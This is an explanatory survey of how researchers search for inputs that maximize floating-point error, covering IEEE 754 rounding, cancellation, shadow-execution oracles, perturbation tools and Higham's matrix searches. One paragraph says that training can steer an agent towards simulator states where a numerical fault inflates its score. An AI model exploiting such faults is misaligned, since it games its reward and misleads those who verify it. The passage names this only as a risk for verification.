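# Searching for inputs that maximize floating-point error

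## Floating-point numbers and why large errors are rare

Computers usually approximate real numbers with floating-point arithmetic. A floating-point number has a fixed count of significant digits and an exponent that places the point, as in scientific notation, so 64 bits can hold the mass of an electron or of a galaxy to about sixteen decimal digits. The computer rounds off whatever does not fit. A single rounding error rarely matters, but later operations can magnify it until no digit of the answer is correct. In most programs this happens on so few inputs that ordinary testing misses them, so researchers have written tools to search for them.

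### The double format

Most scientific programs use the double format of IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic since 1985, which Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues (2023), in *Floating-point arithmetic*, survey in detail. A double consists of a sign bit, 11 exponent bits and 52 bits of significand, the part that holds the digits. Its value is

(−1)^S × 1.d₁d₂…d₅₂ × 2^(e − 1023)

where S is the sign bit, the d's are the stored binary digits, and e is the exponent field read as a whole number. The 1 before the point takes up no storage, because every normal binary number begins with a 1, so a double really has 53 bits of precision. The standard reserves two exponent patterns. All zeros marks zero and the subnormal numbers, which lack the leading 1 and fill the space next to zero; all ones marks infinity and NaN.

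| | Single (32 bits) | Double (64 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent bits | 8 | 11 |
| Stored significand bits | 23 | 52 |
| Gap just above 1 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Smallest positive normal number | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ |
| Largest finite number | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |

Even 0.1 has an endless binary expansion, so no double equals it; the nearest is about 0.10000000000000000555. The difference between an exact result and the floating-point number that stores it is the rounding error. In 1991, an error of this sort led a Patriot battery to miss an incoming Scud missile, and 28 people died. Bao and Zhang (2013) recount in *On-the-fly Detection of Instability Problems in Floating-Point Program Execution* that the software converted time to a real number with only 24 bits of precision, and the predicted position of the Scud drifted from the real one.

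The gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers at a given size is called the ulp, short for unit in the last place. For doubles between 1 and 2, the ulp is 2⁻⁵², and it grows by a factor of two at each higher power of two. Near 10¹⁶ the ulp is 2, so odd integers of that size cannot be represented as doubles.

By default, IEEE 754 rounds to the nearest floating-point number. When a value lies exactly halfway between two neighbours, the standard picks the one whose last significand bit is 0. For example, 10¹⁶ + 1 lies halfway between the doubles 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁶ + 2 and rounds down to 10¹⁶, while 10¹⁶ + 3 rounds up to 10¹⁶ + 4. This rule, called rounding ties to even, avoids the upward drift that long sums would have if every tie were rounded up.

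For addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square root, the standard requires the processor to return what it would get by computing the exact result first and rounding afterwards. The error of one operation is therefore at most half an ulp. If a and b are doubles and the result lies in the normal range, then

computed (a op b) = (exact (a op b)) × (1 + ε), with |ε| ≤ 2⁻⁵³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶

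Software libraries provide functions such as sine and logarithm. IEEE 754 only recommends correct rounding for these functions, but they are still very accurate. Citing the GNU C library's manual, Zou, Zeng and colleagues (2020) report in *Detecting Floating-Point Errors via Atomic Conditions* that the library's basic functions err by at most 2 ulps on ordinary x86-64 processors. So a single operation hardly ever causes a large error in a program's output.

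### Measures of error

Let f(x) be the exact mathematical result and p(x) the number that the program returns. The absolute error is |p(x) − f(x)|. Dividing the absolute error by |f(x)| gives the relative error, and dividing it by the ulp of f(x) gives the error in ulps. For doubles, one ulp corresponds to a relative error between 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ and 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, depending on where the number lies between two powers of two. Zou and colleagues note that an error of one ulp in the distance from the Sun to Neptune is less than a millimetre.

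Ulps suit single library functions, since half an ulp is the smallest error bound that any routine can achieve. Relative errors are easier to carry through a longer calculation, as Boldo and colleagues point out, because the relative error of a product follows directly from those of its factors. Most papers on error search use relative error and count it as significant above 0.1%, which in double precision is at least 4.5 trillion ulps. Relative error is measured by dividing by the exact result, so when that result is close to zero, a tiny absolute error can become an enormous relative one. Many of the inputs that search tools report are close to a zero of the function, and whether such an error matters depends on how the surrounding program uses the result.

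### Absorption and cancellation

Errors become large in two main ways, and small calculations show both.

In absorption, a small number disappears when the computer adds it to a large one. In double precision, 10¹⁶ + 1 gives 10¹⁶, as above. This sum is off by only one part in 10¹⁶, which is as accurate as a double can be. But (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ then gives 0 instead of 1, a relative error of 100%. The error can also build up in a loop. Adding 1 to 10¹⁶ a million times, one at a time, leaves 10¹⁶ unchanged. Boldo and colleagues give the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … as an example. The exact sum grows without limit, but the computed one eventually stops growing because every further term is too small to change it.

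Cancellation is the loss of correct digits when a program subtracts two nearly equal rounded numbers. An example is (1 + x) − 1 with x = 10⁻¹⁵. The doubles just above 1 are 2.22 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart, and x is about 4.5 of those gaps, so 1 + x rounds to 1 plus five gaps. Subtracting 1 leaves 1.11 × 10⁻¹⁵. The addition's rounding error of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ is negligible relative to 1, but it makes the final result 11% too large.

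The subtraction itself made no error. By Sterbenz's theorem, when two floating-point numbers are within a factor of two of each other, their difference is exactly representable. Subtraction instead exposes errors already present in its operands. Goldberg (1991), in *What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-Point Arithmetic*, therefore distinguishes catastrophic cancellation, where the operands have rounding errors, from benign cancellation, where they are exact. Subtracting two close numbers does not necessarily give an inaccurate result.

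### Overflow, underflow and NaN

Some operations have no ordinary result to round. Overflow occurs when a result is too large for the format, and under the default rounding the processor then returns infinity. Underflow occurs when a result is so close to zero that it loses digits or becomes 0. Dividing a non-zero number by zero gives infinity, and operations with no meaningful answer, such as 0/0, ∞ − ∞ or the square root of −7, give NaN ("not a number"), which then passes through nearly every later operation that uses it. These events are called exceptions, and they can occur even when the final answer is within the format's range. Boldo and colleagues compute √(x² + y²) for x = 1.5 × 2⁵¹¹ and y = 2⁵¹². A double can represent the true value, 5 × 2⁵¹⁰, but the intermediate value y² overflows and the program returns infinity.

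### The condition number

How much damage an existing error does depends on the function that it passes through. Suppose the input x carries a small error Δx. The first-order Taylor expansion of f is

f(x + Δx) ≈ f(x) + f′(x) Δx

Move f(x) to the left side and divide by it:

(f(x + Δx) − f(x)) / f(x) ≈ f′(x) Δx / f(x)

The left side is now the relative error of the output. Multiplying and dividing the right side by x brings out the relative error of the input, and in absolute values

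|relative error of output| ≈ |x f′(x) / f(x)| × |Δx / x|

The factor |x f′(x) / f(x)| is the condition number of f at x. The approximation omits terms of order (Δx)², so it is very accurate for rounding-sized errors unless f curves sharply near x or f(x) is almost zero.

The formula explains the 11% error in the cancellation example. The subtraction v − 1 has condition number |v / (v − 1)| with respect to v, which is about 10¹⁵ when v = 1 + 10⁻¹⁵. Multiplying this by the rounding error in v, 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶, gives 0.11.

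A condition number depends on the mathematical function, not on the code that computes it, so it can help distinguish errors caused by a sensitive problem from errors caused by the code. For example, the natural logarithm has condition number 1/|ln x|, which is about a million at x = 1.000001. If that x comes from a measurement with a relative error of 10⁻⁸, the logarithm is uncertain by about 1%, and better code cannot reduce that uncertainty.

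In the other situation, the problem is well-conditioned but the algorithm loses accuracy needlessly. Zou and colleagues use the function (1 − cos x)/x², which tends to 1/2 as x goes to 0. Its condition number near zero is roughly x²/6, so at x = 10⁻⁷ an error in the input barely affects the output. Yet a program that evaluates the formula directly returns about 0.4996 there, and at x = 10⁻⁸ it returns 0 because cos x has rounded to exactly 1. The subtraction 1 − cos x causes the loss of accuracy. Since 1 − cos x equals 2 sin²(x/2), a programmer can remove the subtraction and recover nearly all the digits. Goldberg rewrites the quadratic formula for the same reason. When −b + √(b² − 4ac) cancels, multiplying the numerator and denominator by −b − √(b² − 4ac) turns that root into 2c / (−b − √(b² − 4ac)), which has no such cancellation.

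Error searches normally treat the program's input as exact and look for errors that arise inside the computation. Under this convention, a program can be accurate even if the function it computes is sensitive to small changes in its input. For example, a good logarithm routine is accurate at 1.000001.

### The search problem

*A Genetic Algorithm for Detecting Significant Floating-Point Inaccuracies* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2015) defines the task as searching a program's input ranges for the combination of values that produces the largest output error. *FPCC* (Yi, Yu and colleagues, 2024) instead looks for a set of inputs, each with an error above a chosen threshold. Both versions need either an approximation of the exact result or a way to work without one. The usual approximation comes from shadow execution, a parallel run of the program at higher precision.

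A function of one 32-bit argument needs no clever search, because a computer can try all 2³² bit patterns, about 4.3 billion. Zimmermann (2020), in *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single Precision*, did this for the one-argument functions of the GNU C library and Intel's mathematical library, checking each result against a library that guarantees correct rounding. A full pass takes about an hour, according to a comment in the Rust programming language's test code.

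A 64-bit argument has 2³² times as many patterns as a 32-bit one. At the same speed the pass would take some 490,000 years, and a machine doing a billion comparisons a second would still need 585 years. Two 32-bit arguments take as long, because they also have 2⁶⁴ combinations. The meaning of a reported maximum therefore depends on whether every input was tested. In *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single, Double, Extended Double and Quadruple Precision*, a comparison of mathematical libraries, the figures for one-argument functions in single precision are true upper bounds. The double-precision figures come from a search and are only lower bounds, because the search may have missed a worse input.

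### How few inputs cause large errors

Random testing does badly because very few inputs produce large errors. A relative rounding error starts at about 10⁻¹⁶, so it must grow by a factor of roughly 10¹³ to exceed 0.1%. A single subtraction can magnify it that much only if the operands agree in about the first 43 of their 53 bits. For example, suppose a program computes x² − 2 for x between 1 and 2. The rounding error in x² exceeds 0.1% of the result only if x is within about 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ of √2. A tester who draws x uniformly from the interval will find such an input less than once in six trillion tries on average.

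The measurement that later papers cite for this rarity comes from Bao and Zhang. Their example program computes (x − 1)⁴ in expanded form and branches on whether the result exceeds 0.5. They ran it on inputs spaced 10⁻¹⁶ apart and compared each output with that of a high-precision run. Between 1.84 and 1.85, where the function crosses 0.5, they took 100,000 billion samples. About 3 billion of them gave the wrong output in single precision, which is 0.003%. In double precision the number fell to 8, and a more stable version of the formula brought it down to 2. (Doubles in this interval are 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart, so neighbouring samples can round to the same double. The shares mean more than the counts.)

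The same experiment on four larger programs, three from a standard benchmark suite and one that processes biochemical data, produced large errors in between 2 and 57,695 samples out of 100 trillion, or at most about one in 1.7 billion.

Zou and colleagues (2020) and Yi and colleagues both cite Bao and Zhang's work as evidence that only a small portion of inputs causes large errors, which stretches it somewhat. Bao and Zhang call a run unstable if a branch or an array index comes out differently from the exact run, which is not the same as a relative error above 0.1%. They also sampled narrow ranges around one original input, and gave counts only for programs in which they had found instability. Their counts show how thin the bad regions can be, but not how common such regions are across whole input spaces.

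Zou and colleagues (2015) provide more direct evidence on relative error. For four functions, they tested every possible exponent with the significand fixed, and 100,000 random significands with the exponent fixed. No more than 0.1% of the exponents gave errors within a factor of a hundred of the largest, whereas at least 28% of the significands did. For these functions, the hard part of finding a large error is almost entirely finding the right order of magnitude for the input. The researchers also built a small function whose exact value is 1 for every input. Its worst absolute error is 0.0039062, and errors above 0.0039 occur only when |x| is between 0.0004874 and 0.0004883. Every input runs through all of the function's branches, so a test suite with perfect branch coverage could easily miss this interval.

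How rare large errors are depends on whether one counts real numbers or floating-point numbers. The naive program for (1 − cos x)/x² is badly wrong for every x smaller in size than about 10⁻⁸. These inputs make up a tiny fraction of the interval from −1 to 1 but nearly half of all finite doubles, because doubles are densest near zero. A search that draws bit patterns at random would find this fault within a few tries, while one that draws real numbers evenly from the interval would need tens of millions. Much of the difference between search tools comes from how they sample inputs.

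Researchers usually test such tools on the GNU Scientific Library (GSL), a widely used collection of numerical routines that includes Bessel functions, Airy functions and the Gauss error function. Zou and colleagues (2015) tested 154 of its functions; the 2020 and 2024 papers each used 88. Although experts maintain the library, the relative error of some functions exceeds 10% on certain inputs. Using the same library makes results easier to compare, but it also means that much of the evidence concerns short mathematical functions rather than large programs.

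Bao and Zhang suggest that so much unstable code remains in use partly because large errors are rare, so the code works on nearly all the inputs people give it. That rarity is less reassuring for anyone who trains or verifies an agent in a simulator. The simulator is itself a floating-point program, and its inputs during training are not random, because a policy optimizer adjusts the agent's behaviour to raise its score. If a numerical fault happens to raise the score, training can steer the agent towards the few states where the fault occurs, and verification that covered only typical states would miss the fault.

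## How the error of a single run is measured

A search for bad inputs scores each input it tries by the error of the program's output. Computing that error requires a reference value that stands in for the exact result and a formula for how far the output is from that value. Testers call the source of the reference value an oracle. The choices of oracle and formula both affect which inputs the search returns.

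### Shadow execution

The usual way to measure a run's error is shadow execution, which repeats the program's floating-point arithmetic at higher precision as it runs. Benz, Hildebrandt and Hack presented a well-known tool for this, FPDebug, in *A Dynamic Program Analysis to find Floating-Point Accuracy Problems* (2012). FPDebug runs on Valgrind, a framework that inserts extra instructions into a compiled program while it executes, and does the higher-precision arithmetic with MPFR, a library that computes to any chosen number of bits. FPDebug's default precision is 120 bits, according to *NSan* (2021), a paper on a later error detector, compared with 53 bits for a double.

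When the program reads an input, FPDebug stores a 120-bit copy beside it, called the shadow value. Whenever the program performs a floating-point operation, the processor computes the ordinary double result, and FPDebug applies the same operation to the shadow values of the operands. The outcome becomes the shadow value of the result. The difference between the two numbers estimates the error accumulated so far. For the earlier example of (1 − cos x)/x² at x = 10⁻⁷, the two calculations run as follows, with the errors as Zou and colleagues report them:

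| Operation | Double value | Precise value | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| cos x | 0.999999999999995004 | 0.999999999999995000 | 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 1 − cos x | 4.9960 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 5.0000 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| x × x | 1.0000 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.0000 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 6.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| (1 − cos x) / x² | 0.49960 | 0.50000 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

The last row gives the score a search would use, 0.08%, which is just under the usual threshold for a significant error. A programmer can see from the other rows that the error jumps by fourteen orders of magnitude at the subtraction.

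At an if-statement, the program uses only the double values to choose a branch, and the shadow calculation takes the same one. If a rounding error sends the program down the wrong branch, the shadow calculation goes down it too, so the reference value is computed precisely but from the wrong formula.

Shadow execution is slow because it replaces each hardware instruction with a call to a software library. Kulkarni and Panchekha (2025) report in *Mixing Condition Numbers and Oracles for Accurate Floating-point Debugging* that Herbgrind, a later tool of the same type, slows programs by a factor of 574, and that FPSanitizer, which adds the MPFR calls when the program is compiled, slows them by a factor of 111. Zou and colleagues cite a 2013 measurement showing that even moving from double to quadruple (128-bit) precision makes a program about 100 times slower. At Herbgrind's speed, a search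 that could have tried a million inputs would try fewer than two thousand in the same time.

### Code written for one precision

Extra precision does not always bring a program closer to the exact result. Some code works only because doubles have 53 bits. Zou and colleagues give a simplified example from the exp function of the GNU C library, which rounds x to a whole number by computing

(x + n) − n, with n = 6755399441055744 = 3 × 2⁵¹

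Doubles between 2⁵² and 2⁵³ are exactly 1 apart, and n lies in the middle of that range. Adding n to a number of ordinary size therefore rounds away the fraction, and subtracting n again leaves the nearest whole number. For x = 2.7 the result is 3. At 120 bits, however, x + n keeps the fraction, so the shadow calculation returns 2.7. FPDebug then records an 11% error in an operation that did what its programmer intended. The exp function uses the whole number to split up its argument, so the false error can spread to any program that calls exp.

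Shadow execution measures rounding error, but it does not detect that a program computes the wrong formula. For example, it misses the error from cutting off a series after a fixed number of terms, because the higher-precision run evaluates the same terms. Zou and colleagues describe a sine routine that uses x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 when x is between −0.01 and 0.01. The missing terms hardly matter in this range, because the first of them changes the result by less than one part in 10²¹. But if a program used the same four terms up to x = 1, its result there would be wrong by about three parts in a million, and a shadow run would report an error near 10⁻¹⁶.

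A tester can avoid both problems by taking the reference from a separate program for the same mathematical function. Many researchers use mpmath, a Python library for arithmetic at any precision. Zou and colleagues wrote mpmath versions of their 88 GSL functions, and *DELA* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) later examined the size and running time of such references. The GSL functions average 162 lines of code and the mpmath versions 3,742, counting the library code that they call. On random inputs between −100 and 100, the mpmath versions took about 5,000 times as long on average. A few very slow functions account for much of that average, and the ratio of the medians is closer to 400.

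Tan and colleagues also found a mistake in one of these references. The hazard function of the normal distribution is the density at x divided by the probability of exceeding x. The mpmath version computes that probability by subtracting the cumulative probability from 1. For x above about 13.17, the subtraction gives zero and the reference returns infinity, although the true value at that point is about 13.2. GSL's own code avoids the subtraction.

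### Raising the precision until the answer is certain

No fixed precision is enough for every input. For example, the exact value of √(x + 1) − √x at x = 10⁴⁰ is about 5 × 10⁻²¹. In double precision, x + 1 rounds to x, so the program returns 0, a relative error of 100%. A 120-bit number holds about 36 decimal digits, so x + 1 rounds to x there as well. The shadow result is also 0, and the measured error is zero.

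Faster tools are more exposed to this failure. EFTSanitizer, which slows a program by a factor of only 12.3, gets its reference from double-double arithmetic, which stores a number as the sum of two doubles, the second holding what the first rounded off. This arithmetic can run on ordinary hardware instructions, but a pair carries only about 32 digits. At x = 10⁴⁰ the two square roots agree in their first 40 digits, so the subtraction gives 0 again. Kulkarni and Panchekha use this expression as their example of a missed error, and note that an accurate result can take thousands of bits. On 546 difficult expressions, they found that a double-double oracle caught 65.4% of the real errors, and only 56.5% of its warnings were correct. Some of these mistakes occur because a double-double overflows at the same size as a double.

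Interval arithmetic detects when the precision is too low. It gives each quantity a lower and an upper bound, and rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up at every operation, so the exact value always lies between them. If both bounds of the final interval round to the same double, that double is the correctly rounded exact result. Otherwise, the calculation starts again with more bits. In the square-root example at 120 bits, the final interval runs from slightly below zero to slightly above it, and its bounds round to different doubles. At roughly 200 bits, the interval is narrow enough that both bounds round to the same double.

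Herbie, a tool that rewrites inaccurate expressions, gets its references this way from a library called Rival. *An Interval Arithmetic for Robust Error Estimation* (2021) reports that Rival replaced heuristics that could pick too low a precision. Its developers expected the change to halve the speed, since an interval has two ends to compute, but sampling did not slow down, because easy inputs needed fewer bits than the heuristics had used. Invalid inputs caused more trouble, because early versions marked a result such as the square root of a negative number with NaN bounds, and later operations sometimes lost the NaN and produced a plausible value for an invalid input. Rival now tracks such errors separately.

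The exact value of (√2)² − 2 is zero, but at every precision the interval extends to both sides of zero, so a tool that uses interval arithmetic has to stop at some maximum number of bits. The guarantee covers only the formula that the tester supplies, so for the four-term sine series the interval would enclose the sum of those four terms, not the sine.

### Estimating error by injecting perturbations

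DELA does not use the reference. It uses the compiler to build a second version of the program, in which the result of each basic operation is off by about one ulp, and runs both versions on the same input. If the outputs are close, rounding errors inside the program probably have little effect on the output. If they are far apart, some operation has magnified a tiny change and will presumably magnify real rounding errors too.

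The perturbations can cancel. When x and y are of similar size and both come out one ulp too low, x − y is unchanged, and a dangerous subtraction looks safe. Such cancellation hid two known errors in the first tests of DELA. Tan and colleagues then alternated between subtracting and adding one, two and three ulps, and DELA found both errors.

In its evaluation, DELA detected 48 of 51 known significant errors, each at a different input. Its estimates were also compared with high-precision errors at 2,000 points around each input. The average Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, was 0.80. The Spearman correlation, which compares only their rankings, was 0.57. The paper's abstract gives 0.86 and 0.61, which are about the values obtained by dropping the three missed inputs and one outlying point. The estimates can be far off in size. For the first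 input on the list, DELA's estimate was about 12,000 times the high-precision error.

Tan and colleagues blame the three misses on the reference, but their own example is evidence against this. They cite GSL's routine for the Lambert W function at −6.15 × 10⁻⁴². Near zero, this function almost equals its argument, so mpmath's value of −6.15 × 10⁻⁴² is right, and the GSL error that DELA missed appears to be real.

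They also credit DELA with finding an error that mpmath misses, in the Legendre function ½ ln((1 + x)/(1 − x)) for x near 1. GSL and mpmath agree there to every printed digit. If x is an exact double, 1 − x has no rounding error by Sterbenz's theorem, so the subtraction is harmless. DELA's figure is informative if x is itself a rounded measurement, but it is a false alarm under the usual convention that inputs are exact.

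The same group's next tool, PI-detector, perturbs only the operations whose condition number exceeds 10⁵. *Computing Floating-Point Errors by Injecting Perturbations* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows why it is useful to run the perturbed program to the end. In (cos x − 0.2) + 10, with x chosen so that cos x is almost 0.2, the subtraction gives a result around 10⁻¹⁶ with almost no correct digits, but this result is too small to affect the sum once 10 is added. The original and perturbed programs both return 10, so PI-detector correctly reports no error, whereas a method that looks only for large condition numbers would report one.

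PI-detector missed one of 174 inputs with known significant errors. It also wrongly flagged 13 harmless inputs and correctly cleared 855. FPCC, which estimates error from condition numbers combined along the whole program, missed 34 inputs with significant errors and wrongly flagged four harmless ones. PI-detector took an average of 3.35 milliseconds per case, compared with 34.24 for FPCC and 1,366 for high-precision computation.

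The researchers also tested both perturbation tools on 1,000 linear systems with 3,000 unknowns each, which require far more computation than a typical GSL function. DELA gave its three highest scores to the three systems with the largest errors. The papers describe DELA as 73 times faster than a 128-bit solver and PI-detector as 45 times faster. Both ratios come from the same running times, but the DELA paper counts only the perturbed run. The PI-detector paper also counts the original run, which is fairer because the method needs both runs.

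These results support perturbation as a quick test of whether a given input is dangerous, but not as the objective of a search. For one GSL input, PI-detector estimated a relative error of 10⁷⁴ where the high-precision figure was 1.1. For another, it estimated 1 where the high-precision figure was 10²¹². A search that maximized the estimate would select the first input, even though the second has the far larger error.

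### Results close to zero

Even with a perfect reference, a search needs a formula for the error, and the common formulas differ most when the exact result is near zero. Relative error is undefined when that result is zero, and Kulkarni and Panchekha note that each tool needs its own rule for that case.

Tan and colleagues recommend measuring the error in ulps to avoid the division by zero. This has limited benefit because the ulp also shrinks with the result. If the exact answer is 0, the gap to the nearest double is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, so a program that returns 10⁻¹⁶ is off by some 10³⁰⁷ ulps. The 2017 search paper by Yi and colleagues, discussed below, takes the base-2 logarithm of the ulp error, which keeps the numbers manageable but doesn't change the ranking of inputs.

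Another remedy is to put a floor under the denominator, so that the score becomes

|p(x) − f(x)| / max(|f(x)|, δ)

for some small δ, such as 0.001. The effect is easy to work out for a program that computes x² − 2 for x between 1 and 1,000:

| Objective | Where the highest score lies | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | x between 724 and 1,000 | about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Relative error | the double nearest √2 | 62% |
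| Relative error with a floor of 0.001 | x² between 2 and 2.001 | about 2 × 10⁻¹³ |

At the double nearest √2, the exact result is 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ and the program returns 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁶. This input has the largest relative error in the range. The floor reduces its score to 1.7 × 10⁻¹³, and by this measure the program no longer has any significant error.

The 62% error doesn't matter if the program next adds 5 to the result, but it makes the answer badly wrong if the program divides by the result. A floor of 0.001 can also hide large relative errors in functions whose values are naturally tiny. If the correct value is a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, a program that returned zero would score 10⁻⁷, well below the threshold. Error figures from two search tools are therefore comparable only if the tools treat small results in the same way.

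### False alarms

The search maximizes the relative error |p(x) − r(x)| / |r(x)|, where p(x) is the program's output and r(x) is the reference value. This number is large when either the program or the reference is wrong. A reference that fails on one input in a million would have little effect on a random sample, but a search keeps the inputs with the largest measured error, so it can find those rare failures just as it finds rare errors in the program.

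This happened to the 2015 genetic algorithm of Zou, Wang and colleagues, which used FPDebug as its oracle and reported 18 potential bugs in GSL. In 2017, Yi, Chen and colleagues, in *Efficient Global Search for Inputs Triggering High Floating-Point Inaccuracies*, measured the error on the same inputs again with mpmath as the reference. They concluded that 16 of the 18 were false alarms. Five of the functions show the range of outcomes:

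| GSL function | Relative error against FPDebug | Relative error against mpmath |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann zeta | 9.6 × 10¹³ | 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Gamma | 1.1 × 10⁻² | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Derivative of Airy Ai | 1.5 × 10⁶ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Clausen | 5.5 × 10⁻² | 3.7 × 10⁻² |
| Hypergeometric 0F1 | 5.8 × 10⁶ | 7.3 × 10⁴⁹ |

For the gamma function, the search had chosen an input where GSL is accurate to about the last bit. The two confirmed cases are the Clausen and hypergeometric functions, and FPDebug had understated the error of the latter by 43 orders of magnitude. The rate of 16 in 18 is rough because some of the 18 cases are scaled and unscaled versions of one function with identical errors. Still, the discrepancies are large enough to leave little doubt that the reference was at fault. Yi and colleagues trace the problem to precision-specific operations, such as the rounding trick in exp, and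 note that the group behind the genetic algorithm later identified the same cause.

The faulty reference also affected the design of the search. For the error function erf between −8 and 8, FPDebug reports errors of up to about 10⁻⁷, but the errors measured with mpmath are below 10⁻¹⁵. Zou, Wang and colleagues had used erf as one of their examples when they concluded that large errors occupy a narrow band of exponents, so part of their evidence for where errors lie came from FPDebug's own failures.

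Checking the highest-scoring inputs against an independent reference removes most false alarms, and it takes little computation because a search returns only a few inputs. This check cannot recover errors that the search's own reference missed. For example, a 120-bit reference gives √(x + 1) − √x a score of zero at x = 10⁴⁰, so the search never returns that input for checking.

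## Early searches for matrices that break linear algebra routines

Numerical analysts began searching for bad inputs in the 1970s by running optimization software on their own algorithms. They mostly searched for matrices, whereas the tools in the next section search the inputs of scalar library functions. A matrix search published in 1991 appeared to refute a well-known conjecture, but the matrix it found failed a check in exact arithmetic.

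In 1976, Webb Miller and David Spooner proposed using numerical optimization to find floating-point inputs that make a program follow a chosen path. Bagnara, Carlier and colleagues (2013), in *Exploiting Binary Floating-Point Representations for Constraint Propagation*, credit this proposal with opening the way to search-based test generation. Such a search minimizes a distance between the path the program takes and the path the tester wants. If a branch requires x > 100, for example, the distance could be 100 − x.

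Rounding can make this distance useless. Bagnara and colleagues give a single-precision example in which the path requires x < 10,000 and x + 10¹² > 10¹². Any x between 0 and 10,000 satisfies both conditions in real arithmetic, but in single precision the sum rounds back to 10¹² for every such x. The path is therefore impossible, and the search gets the same distance everywhere in that range.

Miller also wrote software that searched for rounding trouble directly. Higham (1993), in *Optimization by Direct Search in Matrix Computations*, describes the quantity that it maximized over the input data d:

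instability at d = (bound on the algorithm's error at d) / (condition number of the problem at d)

The numerator estimates how much small perturbations of the data and intermediate results can change the output, so a large ratio points to a fault in the algorithm rather than a sensitive problem. The software exposed the instability of the Gram–Schmidt method, a textbook procedure for making vectors perpendicular. However, users had to translate their algorithm into a special numeric code without loops or branches. A later version by Miller and Spooner allowed loops, but few people seem to have used it. Higham suspects this was because it could not read ordinary Fortran.

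### The growth factor

Much of the later work concerns Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving a system of linear equations. A system of two equations shows how it can fail:

10⁻¹⁷ x + y = 1
x + y = 2

The solution is very close to x = 1, y = 1. To remove x from the second equation, elimination subtracts 10¹⁷ times the first, which leaves

(1 − 10¹⁷) y = 2 − 10¹⁷

In double precision, both sides lose their small terms by absorption and the equation becomes −10¹⁷ y = −10¹⁷. This gives an acceptable y = 1, but the first equation then gives x = (1 − 1)/10⁻¹⁷ = 0. The elimination created a number so large that rounding erased the second equation's original coefficients.

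The growth factor measures this effect as the size of the largest entry that appears at any stage of the elimination, divided by the size of the largest entry in the original matrix. Here it is about 10¹⁷. The computed solution is always the exact solution of an altered system, and the standard bound on the size of the alteration is proportional to the growth factor.

Swapping the two equations fixes the error in this example. Elimination then subtracts only 10⁻¹⁷ times one equation from the other, no entry exceeds 1, and the computed answer is x = 1, y = 1. The pivot is the entry that elimination divides by. Partial pivoting swaps rows to make the pivot the largest entry in its column, while complete pivoting swaps rows and columns to make it the largest entry in the whole remaining matrix.

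Partial pivoting still allows entries to grow, as in the matrix with rows (1, 0, 1), (−1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, 1). The first step adds row 1 to the other two, and the last column becomes 1, 2, 2. The second step adds row 2 to row 3, and the final entry becomes 4. In larger matrices of this pattern, the entries in the last column below the pivot row also double at every step, so the final entry of an n by n matrix reaches 2ⁿ⁻¹, the maximum growth for partial pivoting.

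### Direct search

Higham used existing code and needed no special language. He ran the code on a matrix, computed a number that measured how badly it had done, and used a maximizer to adjust the matrix entries. Many optimization methods use derivatives of the objective, but these methods are poorly suited to the growth factor because when two entries tie for pivot, a tiny change in the matrix can alter the order of elimination and make the growth factor jump.

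Direct search avoids the difficulty because it uses only function values. Kolda, Lewis and Torczon (2003), in *Optimization by Direct Search*, recount that such methods were popular in the 1960s and fell out of favour with mathematicians by the early 1970s for lack of theory, though users stayed loyal to them. Higham used two. The method of alternating directions changes one entry at a time and keeps doubling the step while the objective rises. Multidirectional search works with a group of points, 17 of them for the 16 entries of a 4 by 4 matrix. At each iteration it

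1. reflects all the other points through the best one;
2. tries steps twice as long if a reflected point beats the best, and keeps the better set;
3. otherwise moves every point halfway towards the best one, and goes back to reflecting if this brings no improvement.

Both methods only ask which of two values is larger.

For elimination without pivoting, the search started at the 4 by 4 identity matrix, whose growth factor is 1, and after 433 evaluations it reached a matrix with a growth factor of 123,000. Partial pivoting is a better test of the search method because the maximum growth factor for this size is known to be 8. Multidirectional search raised the growth factor from 2.32 to 5.86, and alternating directions then raised it to 7.939. The final matrix was a near-worst case that did not have the textbook pattern above.

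His most striking results concern condition estimators. The condition number of a matrix limits how much the solution of a linear system can magnify errors in the data. It takes longer to compute than the solution itself, so libraries use quick estimates. Numerical analysts regarded the estimator in LINPACK, a widely used Fortran library, as almost certain to be right to within a factor of ten. The first bad matrix that the search returned for it had entries of wildly different sizes, and one could object that the condition number means little for such a matrix. Higham then penalized matrices with large condition numbers, and the search found a well-scaled one on which the estimator still failed. He defeated two more estimators, one of them his own:

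| Estimator | True value | Estimate | Wrong by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINPACK, condition number | 7,470 | 5.37 | 1,390 |
| Higham's, condition number | 294,000 | 4.81 | 61,100 |
| Cline, Conn and Van Loan's, smallest singular value | 0.325 | 43.1 | 133 |

According to Higham, apparently nobody had seen such failures in practical computing or in tests with random matrices. Each of his searches took about 1,000 to 5,000 evaluations, and most finished within an hour on a personal computer of the time. But the searches depended on the starting point. Both methods made almost no progress against his own estimator when they started from the identity matrix, and succeeded only after he chose a better starting point.

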